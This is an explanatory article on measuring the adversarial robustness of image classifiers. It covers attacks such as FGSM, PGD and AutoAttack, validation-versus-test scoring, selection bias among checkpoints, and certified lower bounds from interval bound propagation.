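# Measuring adversarial robustness: internal validation scores and standardised attack suites

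## Robust accuracy, attacks and the two ways of measuring it

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when somebody deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. Researchers have studied it most closely in image classifiers, neural networks that assign each picture one label from a fixed list. They attack the model and count the pictures it still labels correctly, so the result depends on how strong the attack is as well as on the model. Developers usually measure robustness twice, and the two results can differ. They run a quick attack on a few images while the model is still training, then a much heavier set of attacks on a standard test set once it is finished.

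### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model err. The best-known one comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, in which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted every pixel value in a photograph of a panda up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. A person sees the same panda, but the label given by GoogLeNet, a classifier trained on the large ImageNet collection of photographs, changed to "gibbon", as the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) recounts.

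The trick lies in choosing which pixels go up and which go down. Developers train a network by minimising a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image shows, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would make the loss grow. Goodfellow and colleagues moved every value by the same amount ε in the harmful direction:

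$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and L the loss. This attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), needs only one gradient.

They argue that so small a change matters because networks behave in a largely linear way. A linear unit multiplies n inputs by n weights and adds up the results. If the weights have average size m and each input can move by at most ε, the worst perturbation shifts the sum by εmn. This shift grows with the number of inputs, and images have thousands of them. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the images produced by FGSM with ε = 0.25.

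### The threat model

Any classifier will fail if the attacker may replace the image of a panda with a photograph of a gibbon, so a claim of robustness needs a threat model, which states what the attacker is allowed to do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). Capabilities are usually limited by requiring the altered image to lie within a distance ε of the original. Under the ℓ∞ norm, that distance is the largest change to any single value in the image. Under the ℓ2 norm, it is the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, so the attacker can concentrate the change on a few pixels or spread it over many.

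Many papers use CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. An 8-bit image stores each pixel as three whole numbers between 0 and 255, for red, green and blue, and software divides these by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. A limit of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker raise or lower each colour value by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the range, and change all the values at once. A value of 3 can fall only to 0, because the result must still be a valid image. Attacks enforce this by clipping, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains. Some papers write the limit as 0.031, which is slightly smaller than 8/255.

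Real attackers need not keep to such rules, and Carlini and colleagues call this family of threat models highly limited. They defend it on the grounds that its precision allows principled work, and that a model which fails against these small perturbations will almost certainly fail against a more realistic attacker. But a model that withstands them may still fail against a realistic attacker.

### Robust accuracy

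Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly after a stated attack has tried to change the answer. For n images and an attack A that stays within the threat model,

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(A(x_i, y_i)) = y_i\big]$$

where f(x) is the label the model gives and the bracket counts 1 if the equality holds and 0 if it does not. An image that the model gets wrong without any attack counts as lost from the start, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, the share correct on unaltered images. Robust error is 100% minus robust accuracy.

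Ideally, we would measure the share of images for which no allowed perturbation works, but there are too many perturbations to check. A CIFAR-10 image holds 3,072 colour values, and at 8/255 each can take up to 17 levels. That gives as many as 17 to the power 3,072 candidate images, a number with nearly 3,800 digits. Carlini and colleagues note more generally that the worst case is often computable in theory but usually intractable in practice. An attack therefore searches only some of the candidates and can miss a perturbation that works.

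### Projected gradient descent

The usual search is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard tool for both attack and training. Where FGSM takes one large step, PGD takes several small ones and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

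The projection Π pulls back any value that has strayed more than ε from the original image or has left the valid pixel range. (The method climbs the loss; the "descent" in its name refers to the negative of the loss.)

PGD takes k steps of size α, so PGD-10 takes ten steps. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) uses ten steps of 2/255 within a limit of 8/255. A pixel that starts at its original value can therefore reach the limit in four steps, leaving six in which it can change direction. The search often begins at a random point within the limit. Because different starting points can lead to different local maxima, an attacker may repeat the search from new ones. These repeats are called restarts, and the model is counted as failing on an image if any run succeeds.

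The attacker wants to change the predicted label, but the label stays constant until it flips, so it gives no gradient to follow. PGD therefore follows the gradient of a smooth substitute, usually the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. A common alternative, the CW loss, is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the correct class.

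These settings affect the result considerably. Mądry and colleagues tested the same CIFAR-10 network against several attacks, always at a limit of 8 levels. It classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, 56.1% after FGSM, 50.0% after PGD-7 and 45.8% after PGD-20. One of their MNIST networks had an accuracy of 93.2% under 40-step PGD with a single start and 90.4% with 20 restarts. However, more steps do not guarantee a stronger attack. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found that with a fixed step size the loss tends to level off after a few iterations, and that the result depends heavily on the chosen step size.

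### What the attacker knows

PGD uses the model's gradients, which can't be computed without its weights. An attack is white-box if the attacker has complete knowledge of the model, and black-box if the attacker cannot look inside it. Some black-box attackers query the model and observe the probabilities or labels it returns. Others build adversarial examples on their own network and hope that these transfer to the target. Attacks lose much of their strength when transferred. Under PGD-7, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had an accuracy of 50.0% when the attack used the network's own gradients, 64.2% when it used those of an independently trained copy, and 86.0%, just below clean accuracy, when it used those of a copy trained only on unaltered images.

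Robustness research mostly assumes the white-box case. Carlini and colleagues justify this with Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. A white-box attacker can also do everything a black-box attacker can, so robustness to white-box attacks implies robustness to black-box attacks, but not vice versa.

However, the implication holds for the best possible white-box attack, and the attack an evaluator runs may be much weaker. In gradient masking, a model's gradients mislead attacks although successful perturbations still exist. According to *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018), developers can cause it on purpose or by accident by removing useful gradients, shrinking them or obscuring them with noise. In a very simple example from Croce and Hein, multiplying all of a classifier's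 internal scores by a large constant leaves its decisions and adversarial examples unchanged, but brings the probability of the correct label so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient of the cross-entropy to zero. PGD then has no gradient to follow, and the measured robust accuracy is too high. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists symptoms of the problem, including a black-box attack that beats a white-box one and random sampling that finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.

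### Adversarial training

The standard way to make a network more robust is to train it on attacked images. Mądry and colleagues write this as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner part is a search for the perturbation δ that most increases the current network's loss. The weights θ are then chosen in the outer part to keep this worst-case loss low on average over the data. In practice, the developer runs PGD on each image in a batch, updates the weights as though the perturbed images were ordinary training data, and repeats this with the next batch.

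PGD only approximates the inner maximum. The loss of a deep network, as a function of the perturbation, has many separate peaks, and an attack that follows gradients climbs whichever one it starts near. Mądry and colleagues argue that this does little harm. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual images and found that the peaks it reached were far apart but very similar in height. They conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone will find much higher peaks, though they concede that isolated ones may exist. Theory also only partly justifies the weight update. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient at the true inner maximum gives a direction that improves the outer objective, but the theorem assumes an exact maximiser and a smoothness that these networks lack. Mądry and colleagues support the method empirically by showing that the adversarial loss on the training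 data falls steadily.

PGD-10 also slows training because every weight update needs ten extra gradient computations per image, and a longer search would lengthen training in proportion.

### Training, validation and test data

Developers fit a network's weights on the training set. A network can do well on images it was fitted to and badly on new ones, so they keep a separate validation set out of the fitting. They use it to decide which settings to use, when to stop training and which checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) to keep. These decisions also adapt the model slightly to the validation images. If a developer picks the checkpoint with the best validation score out of 200, part of its lead over the others may be luck. The test set gives an estimate unaffected by these choices only if nobody uses it earlier. Rice and colleagues object to picking checkpoints by test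 performance because it leaks test information into the choice of model.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, 10,000 test images and no official validation set, so developers have to set aside some of the training images for validation. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000. In adversarial training, developers attack the validation images too, because robust accuracy on unseen images can fall while it is still rising on the training images (robust overfitting). Goodfellow and colleagues already did this in 2014. Their ordinary validation error on MNIST had levelled off but their error on attacked validation images had not, so they used the error on attacked images to decide how many epochs, or passes through the data, to train for.

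### The two procedures

The internal validation score is robust accuracy under one chosen attack on held-out data. The suite score is robust accuracy on the official test set under a fixed collection of attacks, most often AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein assembled from four attacks that need no tuning by the user. In a typical CIFAR-10 project the procedures look like this:

| | Internal validation score | Suite score |
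|---|---|---|
| Data | 1,000 images held out from the training data | The 10,000 official test images |
| Attack | PGD-10 | AutoAttack; an image is lost if any of the four attacks succeeds |
| Cost | 10 gradient steps per image, repeated after each epoch | Up to 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 further queries per image, once |
| Purpose | Deciding when to stop and which checkpoint to keep | Comparing finished models |
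| Who runs it | The developers, during training | The developers before publication, or outsiders |

The outsiders include the maintainers of RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers. They adopted AutoAttack as their standard test in *RobustBench* (2020).

The difference in compute largely explains why both procedures exist. PGD-10 on 1,000 images takes 10,000 gradient steps, about 2% of the steps that adversarial training with PGD-10 uses to attack the other 49,000 images in each epoch. AutoAttack on the same 1,000 images could take 1.9 million gradient steps, nearly four times as many as the training attack, not counting its queries. Few developers would run that much computation after every epoch just to decide whether to continue training.

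The procedures use different data and different attacks, so their results are hard to compare directly. Suppose PGD-10 gives 54% on the held-out images and AutoAttack gives 48% on the test set. Some of the six-point difference may come from the images. At accuracies near 50%, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points for a sample of 1,000 images and 0.5 for a sample of 10,000. The developer also chose the checkpoint for its score on the 1,000 held-out images. The rest of the difference comes from the attack. Separating the two effects requires holding either the data or the attack fixed, for instance by running PGD-10 on the test images as well. If that gives 53%, one point comes from the data and five from the attack. Those five points are the attack gap, the difference between a model's robust accuracy under the validation attack and under the suite on the same data. As developers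 ordinarily run them, neither procedure measures this gap.

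## What a score under one attack can prove

An attack can prove that a model fails on an image, but not that it is robust there. If PGD finds a perturbation that changes the predicted label, anyone can verify the failure by checking the altered image. If PGD finds none, none may exist, or a stronger attack may still succeed, as *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) points out.

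Robust accuracy under any attack is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, the share of images that the model gets right under every allowed perturbation. Let r equal 1 for such an image and 0 for any other. Let a equal 1 if the model is right after attack A, and 0 if it is wrong. An image with r = 1 survives every attack, so r can't exceed a on any image, and averaging over n images gives

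$$R^{*} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i = R_A$$

The inequality holds only for the images tested, and only if the attack stays within the threat model. An attack that exceeds ε may defeat images on which the model is robust. An attack that uses a smaller ε still gives a valid upper bound. For example, a perturbation of size 0.031 also satisfies a limit of 8/255 (about 0.0314), so a score measured at 0.031 is an upper bound on robust accuracy at both limits.

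A stronger attack gives a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy, as *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) explains, but the score alone doesn't show how far it is above the true value. The gap can be very large. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) compares a new attack with established ones under the ℓ2 norm, on networks that classify digits, traffic signs and CIFAR-10 photographs. Each established attack gave a robust accuracy at least 50.4 percentage points higher than the new attack did in at least one case.

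Upper bounds can't safely rank models either. Croce and Hein tested two CIFAR-10 networks that scored 57.00% and 57.07% under the same 100-step variant of PGD. AutoAttack lowered these scores to 53.42% and 43.48%.

An evaluator can at least catch an attack that is much too weak. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* proposes altering the defence so that it is certain to have adversarial examples, then running the original attack on the altered version. If the attack finds none, its failure against the real defence is little evidence that the defence is robust. An attack that passes this test may still be too weak for the real defence.

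### The worst case over several attacks

Evaluators can tighten the bound by running several attacks, but how they combine the results matters. *New CleverHans Feature* (Goodfellow, 2018), a report on a software library of attacks, describes a hypothetical model with error rates of 3%, 11% and 99% under three attacks. Readers of a table listing all three may conclude that the model resists most attacks, but an attacker would use the one that produces the 99% error rate.

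Reporting only the highest error rate is better, but it can still understate how often an attacker can succeed. Suppose one attack fools the model on image 1 but not on image 2, and another does the reverse. The model's error rate is 50% under each attack, so the highest rate is also 50%, but an attacker who picks the better attack for each image succeeds every time. With n images and n attacks, each of which works on only one, different image, the error rate under every attack is 1/n, while the attacker's success rate is 100%.

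Goodfellow's remedy, attack bundling, is to count an image as lost if any of the attacks succeeds on it. For a suite S of attacks,

$$R^{*} \;\le\; R_S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{A\in S} a_i^{A} \;\le\; \min_{A\in S} R_A$$

Adding an attack to the suite can break images that survived the other attacks but cannot restore broken ones, so the upper bound on robust accuracy either falls or stays the same. The size of the drop varies between models. For the CIFAR-10 network of Rice and colleagues, robust accuracy was 53.43% under the strongest single attack in AutoAttack and 53.42% under all four together. For another network in Croce and Hein's tests, the figures were 31.19% and 29.35%.

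Running PGD with restarts is a simple form of bundling. Bundling assumes that the attacker can try every attack before committing to one picture. Goodfellow concedes that a real attacker who is short of time may not be able to. But anyone with a copy of the model can run all the attacks on it and send the real system only a picture that worked.

### Separating the data from the attack

Let V be robust accuracy on the validation images and T robust accuracy on the test images, with a subscript for the attack. The difference between the internal validation score and the suite score then splits in two:

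$$V_{\text{PGD}} - T_{\text{suite}} = \underbrace{(V_{\text{PGD}} - T_{\text{PGD}})}_{\text{data difference}} + \underbrace{(T_{\text{PGD}} - T_{\text{suite}})}_{\text{attack gap}}$$

The validation images may happen to be easier or harder than the test images, so the data difference can be positive or negative. A small total difference is therefore weak evidence of a small attack gap. For example, if the validation images were two points harder and the attack gap were three points, the published scores would differ by only one point.

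The attack gap cannot be negative if the suite's worst case includes the validation attack, because every image misclassified under PGD-10 then also counts as misclassified under the suite. AutoAttack contains two self-adjusting variants of PGD but not PGD-10 itself, so a network could classify an image correctly under all four of the suite's attacks and still misclassify it under PGD-10. Croce and Hein found a negative gap for one CIFAR-10 network, which scored 52.84% under AutoAttack although its developers had reported 52.81% using a variant of PGD with 200 iterations and 180 restarts. That attack takes much more computation than AutoAttack. The difference of 0.03 points amounts to three images in 10,000.

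Such cases matter little in practice when the validation attack uses as little compute as PGD-10. Re-evaluations of published models usually find positive gaps, often of several points. An evaluator can get the guarantee by counting an image as misclassified if either PGD-10 or AutoAttack succeeds, which takes ten more gradient steps per image. Both scores should use the same PGD-10 results, because a second run from new random starting points may succeed on different images.

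### Sampling error

Each image adds either 1 or 0 to the count, so chance alone moves the score from one sample of images to the next. If the model would survive the attack on a share p of all images of this kind, the standard error of a score on n images is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At p = 53%, this gives standard errors of 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 images and 0.5 for 10,000. About 95% of samples give a score within two standard errors of p, or roughly 3 points either way for the validation set and 1 point for the test set. The data difference includes both errors, so its standard error is √(1.58² + 0.50²), or about 1.7 points. A validation score 3 points above the test score under the same attack is therefore compatible with chance.

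The attack gap is easier to estimate because both attacks run on the same images, so an easy sample raises both scores. If the suite includes the validation attack, the gap is the share of images that the model classifies correctly under PGD-10 but misclassifies under another attack in the suite. For a five-point gap, the formula gives a standard error of 0.7 points on 1,000 images and 0.2 points on 10,000. A developer could measure a gap of that size reasonably well by running the suite once on the 1,000 validation images, without using the test set.

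### The best of many checkpoints

Developers usually compute validation scores for many checkpoints and report the highest, rather than choosing a checkpoint in advance. This selection biases the reported score upward.

Suppose two checkpoints would each classify 53% of all images correctly under PGD-10, but chance gives each a validation score of either 51.4% or 54.6%, independently and with equal probability. In three of the four equally likely outcomes, at least one checkpoint scores 54.6%, and in the fourth both score 51.4%. The higher score therefore averages 53.8%, which is 0.8 points above their true accuracy. On new images, the checkpoint selected for its higher score would average 53%, the same as the other.

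The bias grows with the number of checkpoints. If they are all equally good and their errors are independent and roughly normal, the winning score exceeds the true figure on average by the following numbers of percentage points:

| Checkpoints compared | 1,000 validation images | 10,000 validation images |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| 50 | 3.5 | 1.1 |
| 200 | 4.3 | 1.4 |

Real training runs should show less bias than this. The developer scores every checkpoint on the same images, and neighbouring checkpoints tend to succeed and fail on the same ones, so their errors are strongly correlated. If the correlation were 0.9 between every pair of checkpoints, the bias with 1,000 images would fall to the values in the right-hand column. The bias would also be smaller if some checkpoints were several points better than the rest, because luck would then seldom determine which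 one scored highest.

A developer's choice of checkpoint can be sound even when its score is inflated. In the example above, the developer loses nothing by picking the luckier of two equal checkpoints, and only the reported score is wrong. Rice and colleagues chose a checkpoint using 1,000 validation images, and its robust test accuracy was only 0.2 points below that of the best checkpoint on the test set.

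More validation images reduce both the sampling error and the selection bias, but leave fewer images for training. They do not reduce the attack gap. With unlimited images, the validation score would converge to the model's exact robust accuracy under PGD-10, which may still be far above its true robust accuracy. A larger validation set may even lead to a worse choice of checkpoint if some checkpoints have gradients that make PGD-10 less effective. These checkpoints score well because the attack is weak against them, and more precise scores would make them more likely to be selected.

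### Certified accuracy as a lower bound

Only a proof can give a lower bound on true robust accuracy. A verifier is a program that analyses all allowed perturbations of an image at once and tries to prove that none of them changes the model's answer. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly and for which the verifier finds such a proof. For each incorrect class, the margin is the correct class's score minus that class's score. The verifier certifies an image if it can show that every margin stays above zero throughout the threat model.

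The cheapest method is interval bound propagation (IBP). It starts with an interval for each pixel value, from x − ε to x + ε, and works out layer by layer which values the network's units could take. For a layer that multiplies its inputs by weights W and adds b, the centres μ and half-widths r of the intervals change as follows:

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

Most of these networks then apply a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and IBP applies it to both ends of each interval.

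Interval bound propagation (IBP) is sound, but it is pessimistic because it ignores how the values of different units are related. Suppose a pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.6, two units each copy its value, and the margin is 0.1 plus the difference between the two units. The units are always equal, so the margin is always 0.1 and the answer is safe. IBP treats the units as independent, so it bounds their difference between −0.2 and 0.2 and the margin between −0.1 and 0.3. It can't certify the image because the lower bound is negative. An image that IBP can't certify may therefore still be safe, though a failed attack isn't enough to prove that it is.

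Combining a certificate with a suite score brackets the truth:

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; R^{*} \;\le\; R_S$$

The width of the bracket is the share of images on which both the verifier and the attacks fail. A complete verifier could in principle decide all of them by computing the smallest margin exactly, but this problem is NP-complete, and the running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network (De Palma, 2026, *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*). The difficulty comes from ReLUs whose input interval includes zero. Each may be on or off, so k of them can produce up to 2^k cases. Practical verifiers divide the problem into cases, discard as many as they can with bounds that are quick to compute, and stop without an answer for an image when time runs out.

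### A narrow bracket on MNIST

*Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced CROWN-IBP, a method that trains networks directly for provable robustness. It computes bounds like those above during training and adjusts the weights to keep the worst margins positive. Croce and Hein later attacked one of the paper's MNIST networks at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3. Its certified accuracy was 93.32% and its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so its true robust accuracy on these test images lies between those two figures. The gap of 0.64 points corresponds to 64 of the 10,000 images, whose robustness remains undecided.

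The bracket bounds the error of a single attack. The 100-step PGD variant alone left this network with 95.32% accuracy, which overstates its true robust accuracy by 1.36 to 2.00 points. Square Attack, a member of AutoAttack that searches at random without using gradients, left 93.97% by itself and so accounted for nearly all of the suite's reduction in accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues' own table includes a network with slightly lower clean accuracy (98.18% against 98.38%). They certified its robust accuracy at 92.98% and measured 93.95% under 200-step PGD, a bracket of 0.97 points. Both brackets apply only to the test images. For new digits of the same kind, sampling error adds about half a point on either side.

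### Why CIFAR-10 is harder

Narrow brackets exist on CIFAR-10 too, but only for networks trained to be certifiable, and these give up a lot of accuracy. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, provide a direct comparison. They first trained a network by adversarial training and then used it as a teacher for a second network of the same design, which also had to keep its IBP bounds tight. All figures are percentages, and the last column is the difference between AutoAttack and certified accuracy in percentage points:

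| Data and ℓ∞ limit | Training | Clean | Certified | AutoAttack | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Adversarial | 99.43 | about 0 | 93.83 | about 94 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Certified | 98.85 | 93.98 | 94.64 | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Adversarial | 88.67 | about 0 | 72.41 | about 72 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Certified | 79.21 | 65.08 | 68.39 | 3.31 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial | 73.55 | about 0 | 41.99 | about 42 |
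| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Certified | 53.69 | 35.84 | 36.69 | 0.85 |

On MNIST, making a network certifiable lowers clean accuracy by 0.6 points. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it lowers clean accuracy by almost 20 points and robust accuracy under AutoAttack by about five. A developer who wants the most accurate robust network will therefore choose adversarial training and give up a useful lower bound on robust accuracy.

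The zeros in the table are rough estimates because Melis and colleagues tried the verifier on only ten images per adversarially trained network. It certified none of them within the limit of 1,000 seconds, but a verifier that could certify a quarter of all images would still fail on all ten about 6% of the time. However, De Palma also reports that verifiers fail to certify such networks in a reasonable time, despite years of algorithmic progress.

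Certified results on CIFAR-10 have improved much more at the small limit than at the large one. At 2/255, they rose from 53.97% for Zhang and colleagues in 2019 to 65.08% for Melis and colleagues in 2026. At 8/255, one of the 2019 networks already had 33.06%, less than three points below the 2026 result. Melis and colleagues list a higher figure at 8/255, 40.39%, for SortNet, which is designed so that no output can change by more than the largest change to any pixel value. This makes verification easy, because a large enough margin on the original image proves that no change within the limit can alter the prediction. SortNet's clean accuracy is only 54.84%.

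Similar designs for the ℓ2 norm have higher certified scores, but for much smaller perturbations. BRONet-L, from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), has a certified accuracy of 70.6% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 limit of 36/255. An attacker who changes all 3,072 colour values by 8/255 makes a perturbation about 12 times as long. Under ℓ∞ attacks of that size, BRONet-L's robust accuracy is 21.0%. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) extend this approach to networks with more than a billion parameters and report better certified ℓ2 accuracy than earlier designs.

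## How AutoAttack and RobustBench work

The most accurate robust networks have no useful certificate, so developers compare them by attacking them. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack because many defences had looked robust only until somebody tried a better attack. They blame two features of PGD, its fixed step size and its cross-entropy loss, and also the habit of running PGD alone. AutoAttack therefore combines two improved versions of PGD with two older attacks that work differently:

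| Attack | What it looks for | Budget per image |
|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | The highest cross-entropy loss | 1 run of 100 steps |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | The highest DLR loss towards each of 9 wrong classes | 9 runs of 100 steps |
| Targeted FAB | The smallest perturbation that reaches each of 9 wrong classes | 9 runs of 100 steps |
| Square Attack | Random changes that weaken the correct class | 1 run of 5,000 queries |

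A query runs one image through the network and returns the scores. A gradient step takes more computation because it also needs a backward pass. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as the "minimal test for any new defense", but don't claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

### Auto-PGD

Ordinary PGD uses one step size from start to finish. Large steps cover a lot of ground but overshoot the peaks of the loss, while small steps climb the nearest peak, which may be a low one. Auto-PGD, or APGD, begins with large steps and shortens them when progress slows. Under the ℓ∞ norm its update is

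$$z^{k+1} = \Pi\big(x^{k} + \eta^{k}\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{k}))\big)$$

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\big(x^{k} + \alpha\,(z^{k+1} - x^{k}) + (1-\alpha)(x^{k} - x^{k-1})\big)$$

Here z is the point that an ordinary PGD step of size η would reach. Auto-PGD moves three quarters of the way to z (α = 0.75) and adds a quarter of its previous move, which gives the search some momentum. The first step size is 2ε, enough to move a colour value from one end of the permitted range to the other.

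Suppose ε is 8 levels and a colour value is 8 levels above the original. It did not change in the last update, and the gradient now points towards a lower value. A step of 16 levels would put z 8 levels below the original, and the new value would be 4 levels below it (8 − 0.75 × 16 = −4).

Auto-PGD reviews the step size at fixed points in the run. (Croce and Hein call these points checkpoints, but they have nothing to do with saved copies of a model.) As fractions of the total number of steps, the review points are p₀ = 0, p₁ = 0.22 and then

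$$p_{j+1} = p_j + \max(p_j - p_{j-1} - 0.03,\; 0.06)$$

In a run of 100 steps, the reviews come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each one, Auto-PGD halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

1. Fewer than 75% of the updates since the last review raised the loss.
2. The last review left the step size unchanged, and the highest loss found so far has not risen since.

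After step 41, for example, the search passes the 75% test only if at least 15 of the previous 19 updates raised the loss. A search that moves in a cycle might pass without finding a new maximum, and condition 2 catches that case. Whenever Auto-PGD halves the step size, it also restarts the search from the image with the highest loss so far. Seven halvings would reduce the step size from 16 levels to an eighth of a level.

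The schedule scales with the total number of steps, so in a run of 1,000 steps the first review comes only after step 220. Croce and Hein found that in longer runs the loss rises more slowly at first but ends higher.

They also compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD, using three step sizes with and without momentum, on 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness. All the attacks had the same budget. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD lowered robust accuracy further than the best of the six on 32 networks. Most of the exceptions were networks with masked gradients, on which PGD did best with a step of 2ε. With a step that large, PGD behaves almost like a random search.

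### Why cross-entropy fails on confident models

A classifier gives each class i a score zᵢ, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The cross-entropy for the correct class y is therefore

$$\mathrm{CE} = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The gradient of the last term is the sum of all the logits' gradients, each weighted by its class's probability. Collecting the terms gives

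$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = -(1-p_y)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

The probabilities of the wrong classes add up to 1 − p_y, so no weight in this formula is larger than 1 − p_y. If the network is almost certain of the correct class, every weight is close to zero.

In exact arithmetic, very small gradients wouldn't weaken PGD under the ℓ∞ norm, because it uses only the sign of each gradient entry. But networks usually compute in single precision, which rounds positive numbers below about 10⁻⁴⁵ to zero. A gradient entry rounded to zero has no sign, so PGD leaves that pixel unchanged.

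Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a CIFAR-10 network from *Controlling Neural Level Sets* (Atzmon et al., 2019). They divided all its logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000, which doesn't change its predictions, and ran PGD-100 with cross-entropy on 1,000 test images. With the original logits, almost every gradient entry was zero and the attack achieved very little, but dividing the logits made the same attack much stronger.

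Auto-PGD doesn't solve this problem by itself. With cross-entropy, it reduced the accuracy of Atzmon and colleagues' network only to 79.67%, from a clean accuracy of 81.30%, but with the DLR loss the accuracy fell to 41.16%. Atzmon and colleagues had avoided the problem in their own tests and reported 43.17%.

### The DLR loss

An evaluator could divide the logits of every suspicious network, but would have to choose the divisor. Croce and Hein removed that choice with the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

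$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here π₁ and π₃ are the classes with the highest and third-highest logits. The numerator is the correct class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes, and the denominator scales this difference by the spread of the top three logits. The loss is between −1 and 0 while the network classifies the input correctly, reaches 0 when the two logits in the numerator are equal, and becomes positive once the predicted label changes.

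Replacing every logit zᵢ by azᵢ + b, with a > 0, leaves the DLR unchanged. The constant b cancels in each difference, and the factor a cancels between the numerator and the denominator. Take an image with logits 5, 3, 1 and 0, where the first class is correct, and multiply them all by 100:

| | Logits 5, 3, 1, 0 | Logits 500, 300, 100, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct class | 0.862 | 1 − 10⁻⁸⁷ (roughly) |
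| Cross-entropy | 0.149 | about 10⁻⁸⁷, stored as 0 |
| Largest weight in its gradient | 0.138 | about 10⁻⁸⁷, stored as 0 |
| CW loss | −2 | −200 |
| DLR loss | −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5 | −(500 − 300)/(500 − 100) = −0.5 |

The CW loss (the largest wrong logit minus the correct one) also keeps a usable gradient here, but it changes with scale, so an extreme rescaling could still defeat it. Over the 43 networks, the CW loss gave robust accuracies up to 21 points higher than DLR on the same network and never more than 5 points lower.

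The choice of loss mattered more than the automatic step size. Auto-PGD reduced average robust accuracy to 54.00% with cross-entropy and 48.53% with DLR. The fixed-step version of PGD that most often did best reduced it to 54.84% and 50.47%, respectively. Automating the step size therefore lowered robust accuracy by 0.8 points with cross-entropy, and switching Auto-PGD from cross-entropy to DLR lowered it by another 5.5.

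AutoAttack uses a targeted form of DLR, which pushes the image towards one chosen wrong class t:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t = -\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{\pi_1} - (z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})/2}$$

The denominator has to change because the old one would keep the loss at −1 whenever t was the third-ranked class of a correctly classified image, leaving the attack no gradient to follow. Auto-PGD runs once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image. These are all the wrong classes on CIFAR-10 but only nine of 999 on ImageNet.

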